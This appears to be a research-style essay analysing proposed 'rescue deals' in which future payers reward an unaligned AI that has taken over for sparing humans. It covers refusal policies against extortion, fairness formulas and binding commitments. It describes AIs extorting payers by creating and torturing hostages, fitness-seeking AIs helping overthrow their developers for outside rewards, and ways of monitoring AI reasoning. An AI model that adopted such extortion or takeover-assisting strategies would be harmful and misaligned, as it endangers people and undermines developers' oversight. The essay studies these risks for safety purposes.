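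He has a similar objection to Yudkowsky's approach of insisting on a fair share. That approach works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts its demand to the policy it faces. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asks why the other side should adjust when the fair player refuses to, for fear of exploitation. An AI could reason that many payers will accept a fixed demand, and so choose a high one without considering how any particular payer will respond.

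In a separate exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni accepted that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in. Such an agent can still suffer if its opponent has already committed to a threat and carries it out. In a rescue deal, the humans on the AI's planet would bear most of that suffering, even though it was the payer who chose never to give in.

DiGiovanni also thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He expects extreme demands to be uncommon, because more kinds of opponent would accept a fair one. When a reader asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to future AIs, he answered that the first AIs to face it may handle it no better than human specialists, and that people might build bad commitments into them beforehand. He and Soto see some promise in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the bargaining process that leave nobody worse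 off.

### A solution and its flaw

The 2025 forum post was more confident, arguing that superintelligences need not hurry because the race has no real deadline until one of them looks at the other. Each can think for as long as it likes about what would be fair, without simulating the other, and then bind itself before it looks. An agent so simple that others could predict it without trying would either be too stupid to have any power or be the creation of a smarter agent, in which case the others would bargain with its creator.

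Two agents that commit blindly might still ask for slightly too much. In the post's example, each side has committed to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, a small loss. But the loss grows quickly as the demands increase. Under the same kind of rule, demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, and demands of two thirds would leave nothing. It's also unclear how a payer could use such a rule on a takeover AI, because the payer can reduce what it gives but can't reach the AI's own universe to destroy anything there.

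On April 13, a day after publishing the post, the author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. The estimate wasn't higher because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately. By April 16, the author had found a flaw that might be fatal.

Under the post's solution, agents never yield to an opponent that has committed to a greedy demand. But an agent could gain by adding an exception for opponents that committed before realizing that anyone would make such an exception. The exception seems harmless, because it avoids a pointless clash and can't encourage greedy commitments by anyone who knows about it. Yet if many agents add it, committing to a greedy demand becomes a winning strategy for those who don't know about the exception, and the race to commit first starts again.

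A commenter thought refusal could still work, because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. If enough greedy agents hid their origins to escape this punishment, others would learn to distrust every immovable opponent. The author granted that this might be the better account, but was less sure than before that the race ends fairly.

The exception describes a young takeover AI quite well. Matolcsi's deadline gives such an AI little time to think about payers, so it might bind itself to a price before it has thought about them much. A payer that made allowances for this ignorance would give 900 units to the AIs that had thought least about what the payer would accept.

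## Would refusing to give in to threats also cancel the rescue deal?

A payer can avoid rewarding AIs for committing early by adopting a refusal policy, which is a settled rule of not paying in response to extortion, even when paying would be better for the payer in the case at hand. But the rescue deal also consists of paying an AI not to harm people. If the payer treats every takeover AI as an extorter, it will refuse the rescue deal too, and the humans whom the deal was meant to save will die.

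### How refusal prevents threats

Suppose an AI considers demanding 100 units by threatening to torture hostages. Making the threat uses 1 unit, and carrying it out uses another 5. If the payer gives in with probability *p*, the AI's average profit is 100*p* − 5(1 − *p*) − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 6/105, or about 5.7 percent. An AI that is sure the payer will refuse expects to lose 6 units, so it doesn't make the threat, and the payer never has to refuse it.

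But refusing looks foolish once someone has made a threat. If the payer would give up to 1,000 units to prevent the torture, paying 100 leaves it 900 units better off than refusing. An extorter who knows that the payer always picks the better available option will make the threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory partly to deal with such cases. Under this theory, an agent considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended paying or refusing, rather than what would happen if the agent paid or refused. An extorter who can predict the agent would make the threat if the theory recommended paying, but probably wouldn't if it recommended refusing, so the agent should refuse. Updateless decision theory also recommends refusing, for the slightly different reason that refusing looked like the best policy before the agent learned of any threat.

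The philosopher Derek Parfit had described much the same strategy in 1984. He imagined two people on an island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He uses the bomb to make the other his slave. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. But one day the man with the bomb forgets this and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to change himself, but still irrational to refuse the coconut.

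Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands one dollar to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you are certain you will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Blackmailers may tend to avoid people who refuse to pay, but this one has already blackmailed you. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

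Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider which situations the agent's character will get it into, as well as how well it will do in them. A payer that announces its terms in advance is in much the same position, so the case for refusal is stronger here than in his one-dollar example. But he points out that the engineer's best choice depends on the agent's environment. It would be unwise to build an agent that follows functional decision theory if somebody set out to punish such agents.

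He also thinks that pride could have the same effect as a new decision theory. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who would rather be ruined than submit. In the example above, the payer would refuse if giving in bothered it by more than 900 units. But the pride would have to be specific to extortion, because a payer too proud to give anything to an AI with humans in its power would also turn down the rescue deal.

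### An AI that would kill anyway

Refusing to give in deters the extorter because torturing the hostages would leave it worse off. But the industrial AI saves 1 unit by killing its humans, so refusing to reward it deters nothing and removes its only reason to spare them.

Refusing to give in to threats is compatible in principle with the rescue deal. A payer can be certain to refuse the extorter 100 units and also certain to give the industrial AI 10. In both cases, the payer chooses the policy that minimizes the harm done by an AI that predicts that policy.

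Soares's parable in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* helps explain how an agent can refuse threats and still honor the rescue deal. In a well-known puzzle, a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Agents who follow theories like his leave the thousand. In the parable, both boxes are full regardless of the chooser's decision theory, so the same agent takes both. Such agents cooperate or refuse only when doing so benefits them. They refuse an extorter because its threat depends on whether they would pay, and they would pay the industrial AI because the survival of its humans also depends on whether they would pay.

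### Rules for whom to pay

The safest rule against extortion is never to reward anyone who has humans in their power. Whoever follows it doesn't have to work out what an AI wants, so an AI can't get around the rule by lying about its motives. But the rule also cancels the rescue deal, because every AI that takes over has humans in its power.

A narrower rule is to pay only if the AI did not create the danger in order to be paid. This rule keeps the deal, but the payer has to establish what each AI would have done if no payment had been offered, which nobody can observe directly.

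The table compares these rules with paying every AI that asks. It assumes that each AI would ask for 100 units and can predict which rule the payer follows, and that the payer never mistakes one kind of AI for another.

| Payer's result, in units | Pays everyone | Never pays | Pays only if the danger wasn't created for payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI that would kill its humans anyway | 900 | 0 | 900 |
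| AI that would spare its humans anyway | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI that could create hostages | −100 | 0 | 0 |

If the payer can't tell AIs apart at all, it must either pay everyone or pay no one. Ignoring created hostages, the earlier rule of dividing the price by 1,000 implies that paying no one is better only if fewer than one in ten takeover AIs would kill their humans by default. The possibility of created hostages makes paying everyone less attractive, and could make it ruinous without some limit on how often the payer pays.

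The narrower rule still leaves open how the payer should respond to an honest seller with a high price, such as an industrial AI that demands 900 units. If the payer always agrees, every such AI has a reason to ask for 900, but if the payer always refuses, the humans die.

### Accepting a high price some of the time

Yudkowsky's answer to the person who demands $6 out of $10 also works here. Suppose the payer considers an equal split fair, which would give the AI a gain of 499.5 units. If the AI instead asks for 900, it would gain 899, but the payer agrees with a probability just under 499.5/899, or about 55 percent. The AI then gains slightly less than 499.5 units on average, so it would have done better to ask for the fair price.

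| AI's demand | Chance that the payer accepts, just under | Payer's average gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 83% | 334 |
| 750 | 67% | 167 |
| 900 | 56% | 56 |
| 990 | 51% | 5 |

The AI gets no more from a high demand than from a fair one, and the humans survive more than half the time even at 990 units. If the payer refused anything above the fair price, a stubborn AI would kill the humans every time. In a story that Yudkowsky wrote to explain the idea, children learn to reject unfair offers by rolling dice. Everyone understands that a rejection is not a punishment, because the person making the offer may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

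The payer can treat an extorter in the same way, except that the fair gain is now zero, because the AI would have got nothing from the payer if it had left people alone. In the earlier example, the payer can give in up to 5.7 percent of the time without making the threat profitable, which would save a few hostages if someone made the threat anyway. If carrying out the threat would use 500 units instead of 5, the payer could give in about 83 percent of the time. But an AI needs few resources to torture simulated people, so the payer can almost never give in to that kind of threat. If the payer doesn't know how many resources a threat would take to carry out, it is safest to assume few.

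Random acceptance is awkward for parties that can't communicate, because an AI in another branch would have to know the result of the payer's draw before deciding whether to spare its humans. The payer could base the draw on something both sides can calculate, such as a distant digit of pi. Without a shared draw, the AI knows only that it has a 55 percent chance of getting 900 units. This is worth slightly less than a guaranteed 500, and if the AI has bound itself to accept nothing below 900, the humans die every time.

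An older version of Yudkowsky's idea doesn't need a lottery. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers two players playing four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always cheat. One player proposes to cheat once while the other always cooperates, which would give the first player 14 points and the second 9. Yudkowsky would refuse the 9 points, although 9 is better than 8, because accepting would encourage others to offer him only deals like this. But he would accept 10 points for himself and 11 for the other player. Both would then get less than the 12 points from the fair deal of always cooperating, so the other player would gain nothing by asking for more.

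In a rescue deal, the payer could give the AI 500 units and destroy another 401 of its own. The AI would gain 499, just less than the payer thinks fair. The payer would gain 99, just less than it would have gained at the AI's price of 900. Neither side would have profited from its own view of fairness, and the humans would live. This is better than the lottery for the payer and the humans, and no worse for the AI on average. But the AI must be willing to compromise on these terms and able to tell that the payer really will destroy the 401 units.

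In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a simpler arrangement in which each side gets exactly what the other thinks it deserves. Another commenter objected that each side's result would then no longer depend on how much it left the other, so a spiteful agent could give the other side as little as possible without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's version, each step away from fairness also lowers the payoff of the side that insists on it, and even a very small loss is enough to discourage spite. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes the idea to more than two players by giving each a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

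### ROSE values

Yudkowsky's policy is a rule for how the payer should respond to an unfair price, but it doesn't specify how to determine the fair price. A forum writer known as Diffractor has tried to work out what each side should get if threats must not affect the division.

An earlier formula, the CoCo value (from "cooperative" and "competitive"), fails this requirement. It starts from an imaginary fight in which each side tries to maximize its own result minus the other's. It then divides equally whatever they gain by not fighting. A player with a better torture device does better in the imaginary fight and so gets more under the formula.

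Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". In the calculation, one side chooses its action first, knowing that the other will do what is best for itself, and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The calculation is then repeated with the order reversed, and each side gets the average of its two results. Hurting the other side doesn't help, because it lowers the total available by as much as it lowers the amount needed to win that side's cooperation.

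Suppose the AI chooses what happens to its humans and the payer can only decide how much to pay. The table covers the industrial AI, the AI from earlier that values its humans' survival at 3 units, and an AI that could use 6 units to create and torture hostages whose suffering the payer would give 1,000 units to prevent.

| Payment, in units | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI that would kill its humans anyway | 500.5 | Just over 1 |
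| AI that would spare its humans anyway | 499 | 0 |
| AI that could create hostages | 497 | 0 |

Under the CoCo value, the two extorters get almost as much as the honest seller. Under the ROSE value, the payer pays only the AI whose humans would otherwise die, and pays just enough to change that AI's mind. A single calculation therefore gives the payer both a rescue deal and a refusal policy. The baseline problem remains, because the payer still has to know what the AI would have preferred to do.

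The ROSE price may be too low. One of Diffractor's readers described a baker who has already made some bread and can only sell it or throw it away. By this formula, the customer owes the baker one cent, which doesn't cover the ingredients. The reader suggested agreeing on a price before the baker starts. A takeover AI might similarly have to use 5 units during its takeover to keep its humans alive until the payer could reward it. If it expected just over 1 unit afterwards, it wouldn't spare them, so the promised reward has to cover those 5 units too.

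Diffractor also acknowledges that the formula doesn't rule out conditional threats, which do damage only if the other side fails to give way. If the AI acts first and can bind itself to kill its humans unless it gets nearly 1,000 units, it can take almost all of the gain. If the payer acts first, it can bind itself to offer just over 1 unit. The AI's average over the two cases is about 500.5 units, the same as it would get from an equal division. Diffractor says that such threats are profitable only in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, however much they would hurt the victim. Diffractor later reported finding another formula that provably avoids the problem, though much was left to check.

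For ordinary bargaining, Diffractor advises that you shouldn't change your terms if you suddenly learn that sharks will eat you both unless you agree. The exception is when your ability to walk away was limiting what the other side could ask for. That exception can apply to a rescue deal. If the AI threatens torture instead of death, and the payer would give 5,000 units to prevent the torture, the halfway price rises from about 500 to about 2,500, provided the payer owns that much.

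### When extorters threaten anyway

Refusing to give in protects people only from AIs that take the refusal into account. Suppose a fraction *u* of extorters would make and carry out their threats whatever the payer's policy, while the rest threaten only payers who give in. A payer that always gives in loses 100 units to every extorter. A payer that always refuses loses 1,000 units to each extorter in the first group and nothing to the rest. Refusing is better only when 1,000*u* is less than 100, which means *u* must be below one in ten. If the threatened torture is as bad as losing 5,000 units, the limit falls to one in fifty.

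This comparison assumes that a payer who gives in faces only one demand from each extorter. If giving in led to ten demands of 100 units each, refusing would be better even if every extorter were stubborn, at least when the payer values the harm at less than 1,000 units.

An AI might be stubborn because it can't predict payers, or because it committed to a demand before thinking about them. Schwarz's and Parfit's victims both face someone who has misjudged them. Such mistakes may be rare among intelligent AIs, but a commitment made in advance need not be one. As DiGiovanni argued, an AI may commit to a high demand because it expects payers to adjust to the demand.

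In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, one reader suggested that competition would favor agents that follow theories like Yudkowsky and Soares's, because others would treat them better. DiGiovanni replied that this holds only when others can observe an agent's policy. An AI might learn during training that it does well by making visible commitments to fair terms. But that doesn't mean it will ask for a fair price when the payer has to commit without seeing the AI's commitment first. The same limit applies to the rescue deal, where usually neither side can show the other anything.

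The AI also has to believe that the payer will refuse. Wei Dai points out that people often give in to threats, that governments negotiate with terrorists, and that an AI that learns from people or defers to them may do no better. A payer that gives in to one threat in twenty still deters an extorter who needs a 5.7 percent chance of payment. If it gives in to one in ten, it no longer deters that extorter, and it will refuse most of the threats it has encouraged.

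The hostages who suffer from those refusals might prefer to belong to a civilization that always pays, or that nobody had ever had a reason to create them. Giving in just under 5.7 percent of the time would rescue only about one group of hostages in eighteen. If the harm is bad enough, a payer could reasonably decide that even a very small share of stubborn extorters is too large.

### Mistakes about the AI's motives

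A payer that pays only for genuine rescues will sometimes misjudge an AI. It may mistake an industrial AI for an extorter and let the humans die needlessly, or mistake an extorter for an industrial AI and reward a threat. To deter the extorter who wants 100 units, the payer has to keep extorters' chance of payment to 5.7 percent or less, which means recognizing more than 94 percent of them. That accuracy is hard to reach because the payer has to judge what an AI would have done in a world without payers.

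The test can be much less accurate if the price is low. Suppose the payer never gives more than 10 units. The extorter still needs 6 units to make its threat and carry it out, so extortion is profitable only if its chance of payment is above 6/15, or 40 percent. The payer could then mistake more than a third of extorters for honest sellers without making extortion profitable. At 900 units, it could make that mistake only about 0.7 percent of the time. A low fixed price therefore saves the payer resources and lets it tolerate more mistakes, but the payer will lose the deal with any industrial AI that holds out for more.

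Economic theory gives another reason to worry about mistakes. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) studies a claimant who demands resources and a responder who sees the demand imperfectly and can accept or contest it. The two sometimes end up in conflict even though they know each other's preferences perfectly, and the risk is greater when the responder sees less clearly. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive demands when the claimant sees the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible when the responder's evidence is private.

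Wolitzky's model is only a rough guide here, because its responder is unsure what the claimant has demanded, while the payer is unsure why the AI is demanding it. But the payer's evidence about a distant AI is likely to be private unless the AI can work out what the payer will conclude. Wolitzky also finds that when both sides make demands, each side does better if its opponent can see that side's demands more precisely. An honest industrial AI would likewise benefit from making its motives clear, because the payer would then be less likely to mistake it for an extorter.

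### Disagreement about what is fair

Accepting an unfair price some of the time reduces the damage when both sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, the humans died because the AI's fairness formula gave a price of 400 units and the payer's gave about 286. The payer could instead accept 400 about 71 percent of the time, which would leave the AI no better off on average than it would be at 286.

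It can matter who makes the offer. Suppose again that the payer thinks 500.5 units is fair, while the AI sincerely thinks 900 is fair. If the AI asks for 900, the payer accepts about 55 percent of the time. But if the payer offers 500.5 and the AI follows the same policy, the AI accepts only about 20 percent of the time, because it thinks the payer should gain 100 units, not 499.5. The humans are much safer if the side with the more extreme idea of fairness makes the offer.

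A reader of a later post about this policy doubted that it would work as well outside simple games. When people are dividing a sum of money, most ideas of fairness are close enough that people waste little by using the policy. In a complicated negotiation, their ideas of fairness might be so far apart that random acceptance would be almost as bad as never giving in. Each side could adjust its standards whenever the other rejected an offer, but then anyone could move those standards by rejecting more offers.

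Martín Soto raised the related problem that an AI could try to change the payer's idea of fairness by committing to punish payers according to how far their fair price is from its own. A payer that raised its fair price in response would be giving in to a threat. Yudkowsky answered that a sensible agent wouldn't reward this tactic. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but saw no reason to expect that most superintelligences would.

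### One payer among many

These calculations assume a single payer, but Matolcsi hopes for many. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he expects that a small fraction of humanity, or even a small number of people who lived through the arrival of superintelligence, could fund the whole scheme. This makes the promise easier to keep, because others, such as total utilitarians who dislike the trade, wouldn't need to take part.

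It also makes refusal much harder to maintain. If a small group has enough resources to rescue people from an industrial AI, another small group has enough to pay an extorter. Suppose twenty groups care about the hostages in the earlier example and nineteen of them always refuse. If the twentieth is certain to pay 100 units, the AI makes a profit of 99 by threatening, so the nineteen refusals don't deter it.

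Each of the nineteen then has less reason to keep refusing. Refusal was worthwhile because it prevented threats, and now the threats come anyway. If the twentieth group runs out of money halfway through, the others must either pay or watch the AI torture people they care about. The group that pays may be acting from compassion, and each payment, considered alone, may even prevent more suffering than it causes.

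In the comments on his 2013 post, Yudkowsky describes how a few exploitable agents can spoil the bargaining for everyone else. If people lose nothing by demanding too much when the other side resists, the presence of one person who would give in is enough reason for everyone to demand more. When two people who have both raised their demands meet, they destroy a great deal of value. His remedy is to ensure that unfair demands lead to losses too large for a few easy victims to make up. This works if most of the AI's encounters are with people who resist, but less well if a single threat reaches all the payers at once and any one of them can meet the demand.

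Several payers can weaken each other's policies even if none of them gives in to extortion. Yudkowsky warns that offering someone a worse deal is useless if they can go next door and get the same offer again. Suppose two payers each have a 55.6 percent chance of accepting the industrial AI's demand for 900 units, and the AI can try one after the other. The chance that at least one accepts is about 80 percent, which raises the AI's average gain to about 721 units. This is well above the fair 499.5, so the high demand becomes profitable.

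To prevent this, the payers have to consider their combined chance of accepting. Two payers who draw independently should each accept just under a third of the time, and ten should each accept less than 8 percent of the time. They could also agree on a single draw that binds them all. Either way, they need to know how many other payers there are, which is difficult if some of them are in other branches or belong to alien species.

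Payers can also make the opposite mistake, with each leaving the rescue to someone else. Diffractor ran into a version of this problem while extending the ROSE value to larger groups. In the example, several people share a house with a bomb that will explode unless someone gives it a dollar. An early version of the formula split everyone into two teams and measured what each player added to a team. The team with the bomb had to provide the dollar, so nearly every team was better off without the bomb. The formula therefore gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, and it exploded, although everyone in the house would gladly have paid a dollar. Diffractor fixed this by considering the players one at a time in a random order, which guarantees each at least what it could secure alone. An industrial AI that needs 1 unit to spare its humans is in much the same position as the bomb.

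A civilization could try to protect its refusal policy by banning people from giving in to extorters while still allowing rescue deals. It would need a common standard for telling the two apart, and the power to stop people from using their own resources to relieve what they believe is terrible suffering. Matolcsi hopes for a future with diverse opinions and individual freedom of action, partly because somebody would then be likely to fund the rescues, but the same freedom would let somebody give in to the extorters. Even a strict ban would apply only within one civilization, and an AI that threatens humans may expect aliens who also care about humans to give in.

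## Should anyone bind themselves to the promise now, and on what terms?

Matolcsi first presented his proposal as a commitment. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he wrote that he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations if he lived to see a good future, and he encouraged others to do the same. He published the post mainly because a future AI might read it and conclude that civilizations like ours make such promises. Several commenters, including some who liked the idea, advised him not to bind himself, and he settled on a weaker pledge.

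### Can anyone alive now make the promise binding?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that Matolcsi should commit only to thinking the argument through after superintelligence arrives and carrying out the scheme if it still seems good. He called acausal trade potentially "really scary" and saw no need for a stronger commitment. A payer bound to fixed terms can't withdraw them after discovering that they reward hostage-taking. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, warned that mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who tried to fool young ones. Matolcsi replied that he only offers AIs deals that leave them better off.

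Wei Dai doubted that a commitment was even possible, because nothing people do today would bind the people they become after such a change. Matolcsi explained why he wanted to try. He is afraid now that AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets to prevent that seems well worth it. A million years after humanity succeeds, his friends would be safe, and he might have become a total utilitarian who thinks that giving ten planets to save one is a bad trade. He feared that if he promised only to think carefully, his future self would do so and then decide not to give up the planets.

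In the comments, Wei Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would just ignore. Matolcsi accepted the comparison but said he was asking for only a hundred-millionth of the fortune, and that someone with $100 million might well spend a dollar on an action figure to keep a childhood promise. Wei Dai answered that a dollar matters little to rich people because they have already bought most of what they need, whereas a future utilitarian who values the billionth planet as much as the first would lose just as much with each planet given up.

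The promise doesn't depend on everyone keeping it, though. Matolcsi estimates that an AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the universe through a year's delay. He calculates that 80 people would own that much between them if the eight billion alive today shared the universe equally. He would want somewhat more than 80 people to keep the promise, to leave the AI a profit and to allow for the chance that humanity fails.

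Soares thinks the right kind of payer doesn't need to commit. He uses the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her when they get there. Soares would pay whether or not he had promised to, because he reasons that if he were going to refuse, the driver would have predicted it and left him to die. For the same reason, he expects competent civilizations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and to pay whoever could have saved them there.

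DiGiovanni disagrees about the hitchhiker. In his view, once he has reached the cash machine, he is better off keeping his money, and he doesn't care about worlds he has learned are not real. A binding commitment would make a difference for someone who thinks this way, because he wouldn't pay without one. Wei Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he prefers it to any specific alternative he knows. He said that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because it seems right at the time, not because he once made a commitment.

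Greenblatt thinks committing early matters only for people who meet two conditions. First, they care less about saving other worlds than about saving their own. People who care equally about both can pay later. Second, they follow evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Before they know whether their world is safe, committing is good news for them, because it suggests that others are committing to save them. After they have survived, paying gives them no such good news about their own world. People who follow causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, don't have this reason to commit, and people who reason updatelessly will pay anyway.

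The party that keeps the promise is also unlikely to be human. Another commenter, James Faville, noted that people can't yet make their decisions depend on those of distant aliens, or rescue them, so a successor, probably an aligned AI, will make the trade. The most reliable way to bind that successor would be to build the promise into it, but that would fix the terms before anyone understood the dangers. Wei Dai objects even more strongly to building updateless decision theory into AIs than to committing himself to it, because the AIs might never give it up.

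### How firm does the promise need to be?

An AI that maximizes its average payoff doesn't need much assurance that humans will keep the promise. If it gives up 1 unit by sparing its humans and the reward is 10, it should accept when it thinks the chance of being rewarded is above 10 percent. One commenter suggested that a young AI with no idea whether future humans would keep their word might put the chance at one half. The offer would then be worth 5 units on average. Another commenter expected an AI to mostly ignore such a message in its training data, because there is so much nonsense online.

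Greenblatt sees a more serious problem. An AI gives up the most for humans during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may still be bad at predicting distant civilizations. If its early choices don't depend on what those civilizations would do, they have no reason to reward those choices. The AI can work this out too, so the trade never takes place. He thinks a binding, well-specified commitment might solve this by giving the AI a stated policy to rely on. But a commitment made on Earth isn't enough to save Earth, because aliens or other branches of humanity would have to make similar ones.

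Shlegeris suggested that the AI could postpone its decision by keeping its humans alive until it could simulate possible payers, then killing them if no deal was available. Greenblatt replied that most of the expected loss from sparing humans comes before the AI is that smart. If 0.9 of the 1 unit is lost early and 0.1 later, waiting lowers the chance of payment that the AI needs only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Waiting would also break Matolcsi's rule that the AI must bind itself early, and in the meantime the AI would be holding humans it had not promised to protect.

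A firm public promise is easier for an AI to rely on than a vague one, but also easier to exploit. The AI can study the exact terms and look for the easiest way to meet them, as the managers of the waste-gas plants apparently did. In the earlier example, the AI needed only a 10 percent chance of payment to spare its original humans, so it would already have spared them at the 15 percent it expected without the promise. The promise raised that to 25 percent, which led the AI to create hostages.

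This suggests that the payer should commit more firmly to what it will never reward than to the reward itself. Sparing humans takes so little that a modest chance of payment is enough to motivate an AI to do it, and clearly refusing to pay for hostages could keep an AI from expecting to profit by creating them. But making every refusal permanent would be a mistake, because some AIs might carry out their threats anyway.

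Matolcsi's final pledge leaves some room of this kind. He agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions until people have worked out how to handle blackmail. But he pledged that if humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was. He will then argue for something like the scheme, and spend a significant share of his own resources on it if necessary, provided that no new reason against it has turned up and the only loss is a small fraction of the universe. He invited others who fear AI and are not strict utilitarians to make similarly vague promises.

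The wording addresses the excuse he worried about most. He knew the utilitarian objection when he made the pledge, so it isn't a new reason to break it, and he has already accepted the loss of a few planets. A newly discovered way to exploit the promise would release him. Nobody can enforce the pledge, so Wei Dai's objection still stands, but an AI could treat it as evidence about what some survivors will want. Greenblatt, who considers most commitments unnecessary, also thinks that making the likely payment policy clear is useful because it helps AIs predict it.

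The payer can damage this evidence by deceiving the AIs in its simulations. Matolcsi suggests tampering with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chance of success. A real AI with a similarly low estimate then couldn't trust it. But an AI that suspects this tampering also has less reason to trust its conclusion that someone will pay. Matolcsi is unsure whether the tampering would be ethical and thinks his other ideas may be enough without it.

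### Which AIs would respond?

So far, the takeover AI has mostly been a paperclipper, which always wants more resources. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen considers "fitness-seekers", AIs with more modest goals. They want whatever counts as doing well in training, such as a high score on the current task, and many would be satisfied with very little.

A fitness-seeker might respond to rewards from someone it has never communicated with. Mallen thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that whoever ends up in power will spend something on rewarding past AIs that helped, or on simulating AIs in the same position and rewarding those. Either would take few resources. But the eventual winner might be a hostile AI or a human usurper, and a fitness-seeker that expects this has a reason to help overthrow its developers. Mallen expects the danger to be greatest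 when the AI has an important decision to make, because many parties would then want to influence it.

Offering an AI more doesn't help if it wants only a fixed amount. Suppose it wants 1 unit, and both a rescue payer and a hostile AI would provide that much if they won. If it thinks the hostile AI has a 60 percent chance of winning and the payer 40 percent, it should side with the hostile AI, even if the payer raises its offer to 100 units. It may not have to choose if it can satisfy both by helping with the takeover and then sparing the humans. In that case, humanity's promise would save lives but wouldn't keep humans in control.

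How far ahead an AI looks also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes AIs that care only about their score on the current task from those that care about later consequences. The first kind would ignore a reward that arrives in a million years and would respond only if it thought it might be in a simulation that could reward it almost immediately. Matolcsi's simulations could therefore influence AIs that a purely acausal offer would not. An AI that cares about later rewards might respond to both kinds of offer, but it might also help a future AI take over in the hope of being rewarded afterwards.

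Mallen suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. One method would be to train several copies in situations that look identical to them, with different people designing the rewards, and deploy only the copy that the developers rewarded. Developers could also watch the AI's written reasoning for signs that it is considering rewards from anyone else. If this worked completely, the AI would ignore hostile payers, but it would also ignore the rescue deal if it took over anyway. Developers should probably accept that, because keeping an AI from helping with a takeover protects people more than a chance of paying it afterwards.

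### How much should the payer offer?

Matolcsi doesn't treat his ten planets as a maximum. If an AI would lose more than that through delay, he would give it significantly more than it loses. The earlier examples of hostages and hard bargaining suggest a fixed cap instead. If AIs expect the payer never to give more than 10 units, they gain nothing by holding out for 900 or by threatening something worse than death, and the payer can tolerate more mistakes about their motives.

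The cap fails to save humans whose AI really would lose more than 10 units by sparing them. Suppose some AIs would lose between 10 and 100 units, while the rest would lose 1. Raising the flat payment to 100 saves the first group's humans, for a gain of at least 900 units each, but it also gives every other AI 90 more units. If we ignore the extra threats it would encourage, the higher payment is worthwhile only if more than about 9 percent of AIs are in the first group.

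Tying the payment to each AI's cost of sparing humans, as Matolcsi suggests, would let the payer give more only where it has to. The AI also couldn't ask for more just because the payer was rich or valued human life highly. But this gives an AI a reason to raise its costs. If the payer offers twice the cost, an AI that spares humans for 1 unit profits by 1. If it uses a wasteful method that costs 40 units, it collects 80 and profits by 40.

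The payer could avoid this by basing the price on what sparing humans would cost a typical AI in the same position. Wasteful methods would then reduce the AI's own profit. But the payer would again fail to save humans from AIs with unusually high costs. This rule therefore works much like a fixed cap, except that the amount varies with the situation. Neither rule needs to use much of the payer's wealth. Greenblatt thinks total payments of about a ten-millionth of available resources would probably get decent results.

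### What should the payer refuse to reward?

The payment shouldn't grow with the number of people an AI creates after taking over, or the AI could profit by creating hostages. This rule is an inference, although Matolcsi's single reward for the existing population has much the same effect. The promise should still protect children whom people have after the takeover. Matolcsi wants people to raise children and carry on as before, so the AI has to leave those children alone to earn the original reward, but it gets nothing extra for them. The drawback is that an AI has no reason to treat well any new people it creates elsewhere.

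Matolcsi would give an AI only 2 planets for keeping digital copies of the original people instead of leaving them alive. Keeping copies takes 0.001 units in the running example, so if copies earned the full 10 units, the AI would make slightly more profit by killing and copying everyone. If copies earn 2 units, it makes a profit of 9 by leaving people alive and about 2 by copying them. An AI that would lose more than 8 units by leaving people alive would still choose the copies, which most people would probably prefer to dying without a copy.

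A further rule, inferred from the distinction between trade and extortion, is to pay nothing extra to avoid harm that an indifferent AI would not cause. An AI that cares nothing about humans might kill them with its factories, but it wouldn't bother to torture them. The payer would therefore give 10 units for their lives and nothing more to prevent torture, however much it feared it. The drawback is that a stubborn AI might carry out its threat.

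The payer also has to decide whether an AI that makes a threat can still earn the ordinary reward by backing down. If it can get the full 10 units, it loses nothing by trying for 900 first. If it gets nothing after backing down, the threat is worth making when its chance of success is above 1.1 percent. If it gets 5 units, that threshold falls to just under 0.6 percent. The difference is small, so deterrence depends mainly on refusing the 900 units. The payer can therefore offer a reduced reward to give the AI a reason to let its humans go. A reduced reward helps only if the AI can learn of the refusal in time.

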